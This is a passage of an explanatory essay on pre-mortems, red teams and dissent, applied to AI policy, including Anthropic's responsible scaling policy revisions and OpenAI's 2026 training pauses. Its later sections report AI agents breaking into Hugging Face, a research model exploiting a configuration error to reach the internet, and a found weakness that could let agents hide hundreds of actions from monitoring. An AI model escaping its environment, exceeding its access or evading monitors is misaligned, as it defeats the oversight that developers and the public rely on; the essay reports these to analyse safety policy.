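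In the other test, in 2017, people carried out their plans. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half with a pre-mortem and half with the standard military method of evaluating a plan. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. Two related experiments compared the pre-mortem with a simpler method, in which people imagined the worst case. Among 72 people evaluating a plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but different kinds of reasons. Among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. AI policy is closer to the second of these, but both experiments again counted reasons without establishing which were right.

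The Savannah River nuclear site in the United States has a longer record, though without a control group. Contractors there first tried pre-mortems shortly after Klein's 2007 article. EFCOG reviewed 39 of these pre-mortems, which averaged about three hours and identified 1,232 risks. The official risk registers for the site's projects eventually listed 425 risks, of which 313, or 74%, came from pre-mortems. The other 112 came from later reviews that went through each project activity by activity.

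EFCOG concludes that the pre-mortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but the 74% figure can't establish this. The pre-mortem came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed, and another method used first might have found just as many. The figure also counts risks that teams wrote down in advance, whether or not they materialised. The record does show that busy organisations can use the method routinely for years, and that teams who knew their projects well still missed about a quarter of the risks they later considered worth registering, which is a good reason to keep looking for risks after the first meeting.

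### Pre-mortems run by AI

An AI model can produce reasons for failure in seconds, without the risk of offending a manager. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) had students and a large language model of the GPT-4 generation evaluate the same plan and compared the reasons each gave for its failure, which they describe as a first step. Matching the students' reasons is a weak test, because the students might be wrong too. A stronger test would follow Gallop and colleagues by giving the model a plan whose real causes of failure are known, but which is obscure enough that the model could not have read about them.

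Researchers can also check a model's reasoning by having it make forecasts, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests how different instructions affect a model's forecasts, and one of them is a pre-mortem. Another asks the model to imagine that a year has passed and the outcome "has definitely occurred". This is prospective hindsight, which treats an imagined outcome as certain.

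*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a two-sided pre-mortem. It has the model start from the premise that the consensus forecast was far too high and work backwards to the assumption that proved false, then do the same for a forecast that was far too low. Elsewhere in the study, a prompt directs the model to causal factors that are uncertain and could change the forecast most. These closely resemble the vulnerable and load-bearing assumptions in assumption-based planning.

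The two-sided version corrects a weakness in Klein's original. People who only imagine a plan failing will find reasons to make it more cautious or to drop it, and dropping it can be the worse mistake. Klein now teaches a similar "Double-Barreled" variant, for weighing risk against inaction, in his online ShadowBox Training course, *The Power of Pre-mortems*. In a two-sided pre-mortem of the Illinois law, participants would imagine a disaster that the audits failed to prevent, and then a disaster after the state had repealed the audits because they seemed useless.

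A model cannot supply the silent team member's knowledge of the laptops. Unless somebody has written down that the agency's specialist is about to resign, the model can only guess that the specialist might. It can make a list longer and more varied, as prospective hindsight does, but it can't get insiders to talk, which is the other purpose of a pre-mortem. It might even discourage them if its list were so thorough that nobody felt the need to add to it. In *The pre-mortem mindset*, an April 2026 opinion piece from the Open University Business School, Keith Grinsted argues that managers need pre-mortems more than before because AI can write fluent and persuasive plans on weak assumptions. He offers no evidence for this, though it seems plausible.

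### Why governments keep their pre-mortems quiet

Klein's examples come mostly from projects with a single manager. National strategies have critics inside the government as well as outside it, and this changes how people use the method. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, report using it on many US defence strategies, plans and concepts. Miller learned it from Paul Van Riper, a retired lieutenant general, while leading an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon between 2002 and 2007. He and Rosenblum write that in a couple of dozen concept reviews, the red team and the officials who commissioned it always learned something new from the pre-mortem. They don't say how often the officials changed the concept as a result.

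Miller and Rosenblum then perform a short pre-mortem on the pre-mortem. Opponents inside the government could take the list to the Secretary of Defense as proof that the strategy is hopeless, since a team had found a dozen major problems in an hour. Somebody could leak the results, or even the fact that the exercise took place, to Congress or the press. Participants could use the exercise to water down the strategy or to delay it while they tried to remove every risk. Their answer is to work quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record.

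This protects the strategy, but it also removes most of what Klein's last step depends on. A team can't review its list every few months if it never kept one, a new official can't learn what the previous team feared, and outsiders can't check a government's claim that it foresaw a problem. An AI company or a ministry drafting an AI law would have the same reasons for secrecy. If its rivals or opponents obtained a list of ways its safety plan could fail, they could use it to argue against the plan, and possibly to evade it. The number of published pre-mortems is therefore likely to be a poor guide to how many take place.

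### Informal pre-mortems of AI safety work

People who work on AI safety have posted some pre-mortems on a public online forum for effective altruists (people who try to use their time and money to do the most good). These were discussion posts by individuals, not meetings of a team responsible for a plan.

One post described a scenario in which a model called GPT-8 arrives in 2026, AI progress accelerates abruptly and the resulting system kills everyone. Work on AI safety had grown steadily until then, but it had obviously not been enough. Readers were invited to name the biggest and most obvious mistakes that individuals and the community had made. The writer went first, as Klein recommends. They were spending about 10% of their working time on AI safety and thought that in this scenario they should have given their life to it. They also wondered whether they should have considered more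 public protest. One commenter was starting to feel the same and offered to help.

The post follows Klein's crystal-ball step closely, since the failure is total and nobody can argue with it, but it leaves out the plan. With no particular law, promise or research programme to examine, the natural answer is that everyone should have done more, and the post encourages this answer by stating that effort had grown too slowly. It also shifts attention towards guilt, which may motivate people but doesn't help them decide which project to stop. A more useful version would have people start with one organisation's plan for the next two years and explain why it had made no difference.

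Another discussion concerned longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a major moral priority, which is one of the main arguments for working on AI safety. One participant explained how the longtermist project might turn out to have been a mistake. They gave about a 10% chance that longtermism was simply wrong. They thought it more likely that longtermism was right but that trying to influence the distant future directly had been a bad strategy, and that people should have done something else first. A second participant put perhaps 5% on the community losing sight of its values, either by growing too quickly or because some groups within it became too powerful. This participant also wondered how detailed such an exercise could become before it was too complicated to help.

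A reader added up the first participant's figures, reached 65 percentage points and asked whether the missing third stood for "something else happened". The participant replied that the figures shouldn't simply be added, because some of the possibilities overlapped, and that they did not assume failure in the first place. Klein's exercise does assume failure, so a probability attached to a reason there would be the chance that it caused the failure. The participant's figures were the chances of each failure happening at all. If the participant thought that the project had a 50% chance of failing in some way, a 10% chance that longtermism was wrong would account for a fifth of the failures. Without the overall figure, nobody can tell how much of the danger the list covers.

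The most ambitious of the posts proposed a pre-mortem of safety work that increases existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It would cover projects in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and AI governance, but not those that merely waste money. The author wrote the proposal in one two-hour session to meet a deadline and warned that it was probably confused in places.

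Its clearest example is a house-cleaning robot. Nobody will buy one until its makers have taught it what people want, such as leaving the ornaments in one piece, so companies have to solve part of the alignment problem before they can sell it. Solving that part for a weak system makes the system profitable, and the profits pay for more powerful systems on which the same technique may fail. The proposal also suggests that teaching AI systems to understand what people want by modelling human beings could make them better at deceiving their operators. In governance, it lists the risks that industry will capture its regulators and that companies will use ethical language as a substitute for change.

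To find out whether any of this was happening, the author proposed confidential interviews with people inside alignment projects. The public report would give only five facts about each project:

- whether the organisation had a process for managing accidental harm;
- whether anybody independent had checked that process;
- whether the organisation had ever cut back a project as a result;
- whether dangerous capabilities had been the reason;
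- whether the interviewers believed that the project did more good than harm.

The report would also name any organisation that refused to take part. Such a short list reveals little that a rival could use, which partly addresses Miller and Rosenblum's worry about leaks. Answers to the question about cutting back a project could show whether anybody changed course, which is evidence that most pre-mortems lack.

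The post gives a design for these interviews but no results. Commenters mainly discussed a different danger it mentions, that an almost-aligned AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, and one asked for a more realistic example of how this could happen. The author foresaw that employees would tend to describe their own projects favourably, and that an unproven accusation could damage good projects and the people in them, so part of the work would have to stay private. Because the author belonged to the small community under examination, they also expected to go easy on it and wanted relative outsiders to check the work.

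## Millennium Challenge 2002 and what makes a red team useful

A red team is freer than insiders to criticise a plan, but the plan's owners can still make the team ineffective by deciding which of its moves count. This happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise in which the team playing the enemy crippled a simulated American fleet and the organisers then restored most of it.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a military exercise, required by Congress, that combined live troops with computer simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with the help of a large database about the enemy. More than 13,500 service members took part at 25 sites in July and August 2002, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability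 to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) puts the cost at $250 million.

### The attack and what followed

The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The American side, called Blue, faced a general who controlled the south of a country called Red. Paul Van Riper, the retired officer who taught Miller the pre-mortem, played the general. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002), stayed secret until the department released part of it in 2024.

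Blue sent Van Riper an ultimatum that expired on 27 July and ignored his two attempts to open talks. He concluded that an attack was coming and struck first with ships, aircraft and missiles. Some of the attacks came from commercial vessels, and the American battle group lost within ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive. Blue had warning signs. It noted in its 15 July intelligence summary that Red seemed to be practising a simultaneous strike on an important American ship, and on 26 July it did not react when Van Riper rehearsed with about two-thirds of his aircraft.

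A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged from the simulation that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. He later removed one cruiser from his count after learning that a software fault had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. The exercise controllers counted only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper explains in his report that they had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

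The controllers also limited what Red could do next. Red could not start a fight for 12 hours of every day, although Blue could under the final version of this rule. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to his chief of staff. Controllers had Red's air-defence radars switched on so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue's surveillance failed to find Van Riper's character, so the controllers scripted the character's location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

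### The organisers' defence

Many of these decisions had practical reasons. Live troops had to land on fixed dates, and the simulated battlefield had to match. The organisers imposed the night rule because they had too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. Red could not shoot down transport aircraft because the computer that tracked American deployments was also being used for real work and nobody could interrupt it. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer of Joint Forces Command acknowledged that the organisers had constrained Van Riper at some points, and said they did so to keep the experiment running. The exercise was also meant to assess 20 initiatives that did not directly support the main concept, including a system for planning missions on the way to a war. Joint Forces Command would have learned little about these if the exercise had ended after the first battle.

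These are good reasons for refloating the ships, but they don't make Blue's later victory evidence for the concept. The command's spokesman, Captain John Carman, nevertheless said the exercise had validated all the major concepts, and that recommendations on doctrine, training and procurement would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, calls the exercise "more demonstration than experiment".

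Van Riper was hardly neutral, and he saw the exercise only from Red's side. He criticised Blue for sending almost no propaganda, but the controllers later told him that Blue had produced plenty and that it had somehow never reached his team. He was careful in other respects, rating separately how much each constraint would distort an assessment of the concept and calling several of the effects minor. He gave one of his harshest ratings to the scripting after 29 July, because from then on Blue had no opponent who could win. He also warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence. Blue had fired 117 interceptors, but the United States would have owned only 50 even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

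Joint Forces Command was developing the concept, and it also set the rules, judged the results and announced what they meant, so Van Riper could expose a weakness without anyone having to address it. A company could treat a red team testing its safety promise the same way. If the team showed that a product manager could avoid outside testing by calling a new model an update, the company could rule that none of its managers would do that, and then announce that the promise had survived an independent challenge.

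The Defense Science Board describes an older case in which a real battle followed the game. In May 1942 the Japanese navy spent four days gaming its plan to attack Midway. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against Japan. Somebody asked how the Japanese carriers would respond if an American carrier force appeared on their flank, as one did in the battle, and got a vague answer. Many officers disliked the plan but kept quiet. Hindsight makes such stories neater, since nobody records the games in which the umpires were overruled and the plan then worked, but somebody did raise the right question a month before the battle, and the navy did not prepare for it.

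### What a red team needs

The board judged the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Its recommendations largely agree with those in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook. Both sets of recommendations draw on experience rather than on comparisons of similar plans with and without a red team.

A red team needs a clear question from somebody with the authority to ask it. Members of the board recalled that the red teams they had served on rarely received a clear objective. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a sponsor to set the "exam question" and define the scope. For the AI company's promise, the sponsor should be the board of directors rather than the head of product, who has a release date to protect. Most organisations call for a red team only after spending heavily on the plan, but a harsh review at the very start can kill a promising idea.

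Independence and access are harder to combine. A team that works closely with the planners may start guessing what they want to hear. If it keeps its distance, it may know too little to be more useful than any other outside critic. The Defense Science Board's best example of combining the two is a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, to look for ways the Soviet Union could threaten American missile submarines. Its team had stable funding and detailed knowledge of the submarines, and it answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections.

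The US missile defence programme used a very different kind of team, in which groups of about six young officers and civilians, most of them recent engineering graduates, tried to defeat American defences using commercial software and standard machine tools. They had no classified information, because the aim was to find out what an unsophisticated enemy could do. They completed more than a dozen projects, and some of their devices worked in flight tests. The board still could not tell whether the groups had much impact on the programme. It does not explain why, but it mentions no official who had to act on what they built.

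The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a red team of four to eight members, ideally six, with a mix of experts and good analysts who are new to the subject. For the AI promise, the team might consist of two engineers who have released models, a contracts lawyer, a former regulator and two people who have never worked in AI.

When a red team plays an opponent, it has to work from that opponent's aims and habits. Blue's planners failed to do this in Millennium Challenge. They expected that once they had destroyed Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper instead used couriers for his most sensitive messages, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights. Blue's planners had a database that described his methods, but they kept relying on their usual countermeasures.

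One exercise in the British handbook guards against this mistake by having planners write down how each side sees itself and the other. A testing laboratory, for instance, may see itself as a guardian of public safety, while the head of product sees it as a replaceable supplier. This comparison makes a plan that relies on the laboratory's authority look weaker. Besides a rival or an enemy, the opponent could be the official who enforces a law, as in a later test of California's SB 1047.

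Finally, somebody has to respond to the findings. The UK Ministry of Defence says the sponsor must be prepared to accept and act on them. The Defense Science Board asks only for serious consideration, which leaves the sponsor free to reject a finding. This standard is more reasonable because red teams can be wrong, but it is easier to fake. A US Air Force red team described by the board measures its success by whether its data have changed a development plan or a purchase. Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each problem, ranking it by risk and checking that the remedy has not created a new one. A policy's owner could be required to answer every serious finding in writing by a fixed date, with reasons for any rejection.

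Neither the board nor the British handbook lists an independent umpire among its requirements. Millennium Challenge and Midway both suggest adding one. Anyone who runs a crisis game about AI, as RAND has done with officials and experts, also has to decide who may overrule the players.

Even a good red team's findings go out of date. Majumdar and colleagues point out that conditions keep changing after a red team has tested a system, so its owners need to keep monitoring it. The same is true of AI policies. Suppose a red team approves the company's promise while the company releases two large models a year. If the company later moves to small weekly updates, the word "release" will cover something different and the team's approval will mean little. The company should agree in advance which changes will bring the team back.

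### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Organisations often assign someone to disagree. After the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions. Psychologists have tested whether assigned critics help, and whether sincere ones help more.

On the first question, Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with Mason's dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. Among 25 groups given a complex planning task, those using devil's advocacy produced better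 assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues studied the second question. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant had to decide how much compensation somebody should receive. Each participant learned that two other members of her group agreed with her that it should be low. In some groups a third member argued for a high figure, either because that was the member's true opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both situations. Participants then listed their thoughts about the compensation case. Those who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original view, while those who heard a real dissenter considered a wider range of possibilities.

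Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether devil's advocates are less effective only because participants don't know what they really believe. They compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one who was known to disagree with the assigned position, and one who was known to agree with it. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the real dissenter did better than all three. Even the devil's advocate who believed the argument did worse, so being given the role seems to have been enough to weaken the effect.

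In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests one reason is that people can't really argue with somebody who is only pretending. She adds that a real challenge to a majority frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

The two sets of results are compatible if an assigned critic is better than none and a sincere one is better still. But Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate can strengthen people's original views suggests that an assigned critic isn't always better than none. This matters for red teams, whose members are assigned to criticise. A sponsor could reduce the problem by recruiting people who criticised the plan before anyone asked them to. For the AI promise, an engineer who resigned because she thought the tests were useless would be a better choice than a loyal colleague told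 to be difficult. She might have a grievance, so the team would need other members who could check her claims.

These experiments don't show that red teams improve policy. The participants worked in small groups on set tasks, with no careers or budgets at stake, and the majority had no power to change the rules after losing the argument. The researchers measured thoughts, assumptions and solutions, but nobody carried out the resulting plans. Unlike the participants, a red team can work for months and produce evidence that is convincing whether or not the team believes its own argument, such as a device that defeats a missile defence in a flight test.

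### A permanent red team for technology policy

In *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, David Bray of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, proposes that the new Trump administration create a standing red team to examine every US technology policy before it is issued. AI systems would generate ways in which foreign governments and other adversaries could exploit the draft, and human experts would assess the diplomatic consequences and look for anything the AI had missed. The results would feed into the National Security Council's deliberations.

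Bray gives three examples of what such a team might catch. Iran used front companies to evade controls on technology with military uses, then helped other countries do the same. Russia used strict American rules on space technology as a selling point for its own rocket engines. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In each case, the other side's response left the United States worse off than the drafters had intended.

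The examples are weaker as evidence that AI would have found these responses in time. Bray argues that his team could have predicted China's December 2024 restrictions on gallium and germanium, but he also describes China using the same two metals in this way in 2022–2023. An official who had followed the news could therefore have made the same prediction without AI. A fairer test would give an AI system the text of an old policy, withhold everything that happened afterwards, and count how many of the real responses it found and how many false alarms it raised. Bray also expects the team to speed up policymaking by replacing rounds of consultation between departments. That is possible, but a compulsory review of every policy could just as easily add to the delay.

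The UK Ministry of Defence prefers a new team for each project. A permanent team saves the time needed to assemble one and can build up expertise, but over the years it can also become part of the bureaucracy it is supposed to challenge. The Navy's submarine programme suggests that a permanent team can stay useful if it reports to someone outside the programme it examines. Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023) describes a similar British team, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which gives independent advice directly to the Defence Secretary and tests strategies before the ministry carries them out.

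Bray's proposal would oblige the government to have each policy examined by a red team, but it doesn't specify who must answer the findings or what happens if a department rejects them. A department that had already decided on an export control could wait for the red team's report, ignore it and issue the control unchanged. The simplest remedy would be to require the official who signs the policy to also sign a reply to the red team.

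## The 2024 plan to hold AI companies to conditional commitments

In 2024 many people in AI safety were following roughly the same plan, but it had no agreed written version, and nobody was responsible for it, so nobody could have responded to a red team's findings. In early 2026 Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had worked on the original proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), wrote a series of blog posts called *Have we already lost?* (2026), in which he described the plan as he had understood it in mid-2024.

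### Three steps and their assumptions

The first step was to gain time by having companies promise in their RSPs to stop building more powerful models if tests showed danger and the safeguards weren't ready. A less popular alternative was for a careful company to get so far ahead that it could use months of its lead to work on safety. The second step was to build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and to control it with techniques that might fail on stronger systems. The third was to turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions. Chan thinks this step got the least attention because many people hoped to improvise.

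He lists four assumptions behind the plan. Nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but there might be enough political will for promises to pause once the danger became real. Researchers couldn't solve alignment in time without help from AI. They could get a lot of useful work out of fairly weak AI systems. And they could describe the unsolved problems precisely enough for AI to work on them.

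Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is a useful check on Chan's memory, because Bowman wrote it before anyone knew how the plan would turn out. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He stresses that the list commits Anthropic to nothing and that most of his colleagues would dispute some of it. His three stages are close to Chan's steps. In the first, researchers prepare. In the second, they have AI systems "do our homework". By the third, when AI is broadly superhuman, they have either solved the main safety problems or probably run out of chances to do so.

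Bowman assumes that AI can reach human level and go well beyond it. He thinks it will probably reach human level this decade, in a business, political and cultural setting not wildly different from that of 2024, and could then speed up AI research so much that superhuman systems follow within months or a few years. He also assumes that such systems could pursue real-world goals for long stretches without supervision, and could do enormous damage if companies deployed them carelessly. In his view, alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems get stronger. He further assumes that danger rises roughly in step with capability, and he treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps Anthropic's top priority during the first stage.

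One reader objected that Chan had described "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, California, rather than the whole field's plan. The reader added that Lightcone, which runs the forum where Chan posted, had put much of its work into keeping other plans viable. The objection seems fair, since people campaigning for an outright halt to AI development, for instance, rejected Chan's first assumption. But the Constellation plan directed a lot of talent towards Anthropic and towards testing models for dangerous abilities, so its failures affected people who had never agreed to it.

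### How the promises weakened

The idea of an RSP came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's online version history (Anthropic 2026), though Chan dates it to 2024. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a capability level for which Anthropic lacked adequate protections, the company would pause development and deployment.

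As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), even the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. And it dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the next threshold, because Anthropic judged that the science of testing was too immature to support one.

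In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop people with little training from using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says ASL-3 dangers would come mainly from large numbers of users bypassing a model's restrictions. That is plausible, but the company still relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

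Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic mainly argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

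Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of a top research team. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when the 2024 plan most depended on somebody stopping.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also report a less obvious argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause or take very expensive precautions.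 On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing doesn't prove a motive, since Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite for about a year, but it does show that a lot could depend on an uncertain judgement.

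Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by then. Chan considers those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind the next best, though much less strict than Anthropic's about when a company may keep a model in use. Many of the rest never mention withdrawing a model, and he thinks xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may already have broken its own policy. In 2024 Bowman proposed that a good RSP should still reassure outsiders if a rival adopted it and put someone in charge of it who thought the dangers were mostly nonsense, or at least that the rival's failure should be obvious to everyone. Version 3.0 would struggle to meet the first condition, because a sceptic could publish a thin report and set easy goals. It does better on the second, because outsiders could compare that report with a good one.

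### The assumptions in hindsight

The table below applies assumption-based planning to the 2024 plan for the period from mid-2024 to the end of 2026. It includes Chan's and Bowman's assumptions and some that neither of them states.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | What had happened by late 2026 | Signpost that could have shown it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company will keep its promise to pause even if rivals carry on | Yes: this was the main way to buy time | Anthropic dropped the promise; OpenAI slowed one model under its own policy | October 2024: Anthropic widens its exception for careless rivals |
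| Other companies will adopt policies of similar strictness | Yes: a company that stops alone falls behind | Eleven adopted policies, many of them weaker | The first policy from a rival that never mentions stopping |
| Tests will show clearly when a model is dangerous | Yes: without a clear result, nobody knows when to pause | Evidence on biological weapons stayed ambiguous for months | October 2024: Anthropic drops its fixed safety margin |
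| Safeguards will be ready before the models that need them | Yes | Failing, above all for security against hostile states | March 2025: METR finds that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially |
| Politics will stay much as it was in 2024 | Yes for national law, less so for company promises | Failed in Washington; some US states and the EU passed laws that drew on RSPs | November 2024: the US election |
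| Rough safety techniques will work on AI that speeds up research | Yes | Held better than some expected, until AI agents got past OpenAI's controls | An AI agent leaves its test environment without permission |
| Somebody will turn the AI's work into solutions | Yes: this was the last step | Unclear | A year passes and no organisation has taken on the job |
| The field can depend heavily on one company | Yes, if outsiders are to check that company | In Chan's view, Anthropic now has most of the talent | One company hires more than half of new safety researchers |
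| AI will reach human level this decade | No: a later date would give the plan more time | Still open | None needed |

The failures were connected. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. The old RSP implied that the company would then have to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Because progress was fast, the conditional promise had become close to a promise to stop, and Anthropic withdrew it before the condition applied.

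Ambiguous test results made this worse. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the danger from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite running a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high. Karnofsky calls the gap between the two a "grey zone" and thinks that a company that paused alone in it would appear to be crying wolf.

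The US election removed the most obvious remedy, a law binding every company. According to an early-2025 forum post, many people in AI governance had either expected another Democratic administration or built their plans around one. Chan writes that the new administration revoked or opposed many of the developments he had counted as progress, and made international cooperation harder by antagonising allies. Company promises didn't strictly need federal support, but they were much more attractive as a stopgap until a law passed than as a permanent arrangement.

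Chan's claim about talent is harder to check because he gives no headcount. He estimates that Anthropic employed the largest share of AI safety talent in 2024, weighted by skill, and a clear majority by 2026. He also claims that the community no longer had an independent existence, which readers disputed by pointing to the many safety organisations outside Anthropic. One reader thought this claim was plausible for technical work but false for policy and public opinion. If Chan is even roughly right, most of the people best qualified to judge version 3.0 worked for Anthropic, which wrote it.

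### What stopped training in the summer of 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its RSP, Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Within six months, OpenAI had done something close to that kind of pause or slowdown.

OpenAI's equivalent of an RSP is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a version that requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks for an unreleased model called Astra (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework required this,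 according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A threshold caused the slowdown, much as the 2024 plan intended.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by halting all work in its research clusters that let its frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI later let work resume case by case.

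The best-known pause had both causes. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It cited the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August under stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

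The stricter rules did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August. Its RSP does not seem to have required the pause. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 leaves out cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed only as a danger under assessment. In mid-August the company said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Since April, however, the policy has explicitly allowed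 Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

Whether these pauses count as a success for the 2024 plan depends on whether the plan needed more time for research or only adequate safeguards. The two OpenAI pauses with a published length total 25 days. At the four-month rate from the Illinois example, that is about a fifth of one doubling in task length, which is very little extra time for research. But an RSP only requires a company to wait until its safeguards are adequate, so a short pause is enough if the safeguards then work.

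The evidence on that is mixed. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, and the company fixed them. It said they had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two reviewers have not verified the repairs, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

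OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by mid-August, within two weeks of slowing Astra because of it. The new version could be stricter, but anyone relying on the August slowdown as a precedent would need to read that version first.

### Why Chan thinks the plan isn't lost

Chan's third post answers no to the question in its title. Some of his reasons were already true in 2024. Almost nobody in AI companies or government wants to die because of a misaligned AI, the American public distrusts AI and large technology companies, and most of the government institutes and company teams working on safety have survived. He admits that the public worries mainly about jobs and electricity. One reader thought this distrust could easily produce policies that did nothing about catastrophic risk, or made it worse.

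He also finds some benefit in the bad news. People once had only abstract arguments about AI's dangers, but fast progress has given them concrete ones to discuss, such as models that find security flaws in software. American hostility towards Europe has made it more conceivable that European governments would act against a dangerous American AI project. A reader asked what those governments could do, and suggested that the Netherlands could stop supplying the equipment used to make advanced chips, which would slow the growth of computing power but not remove what companies already have.

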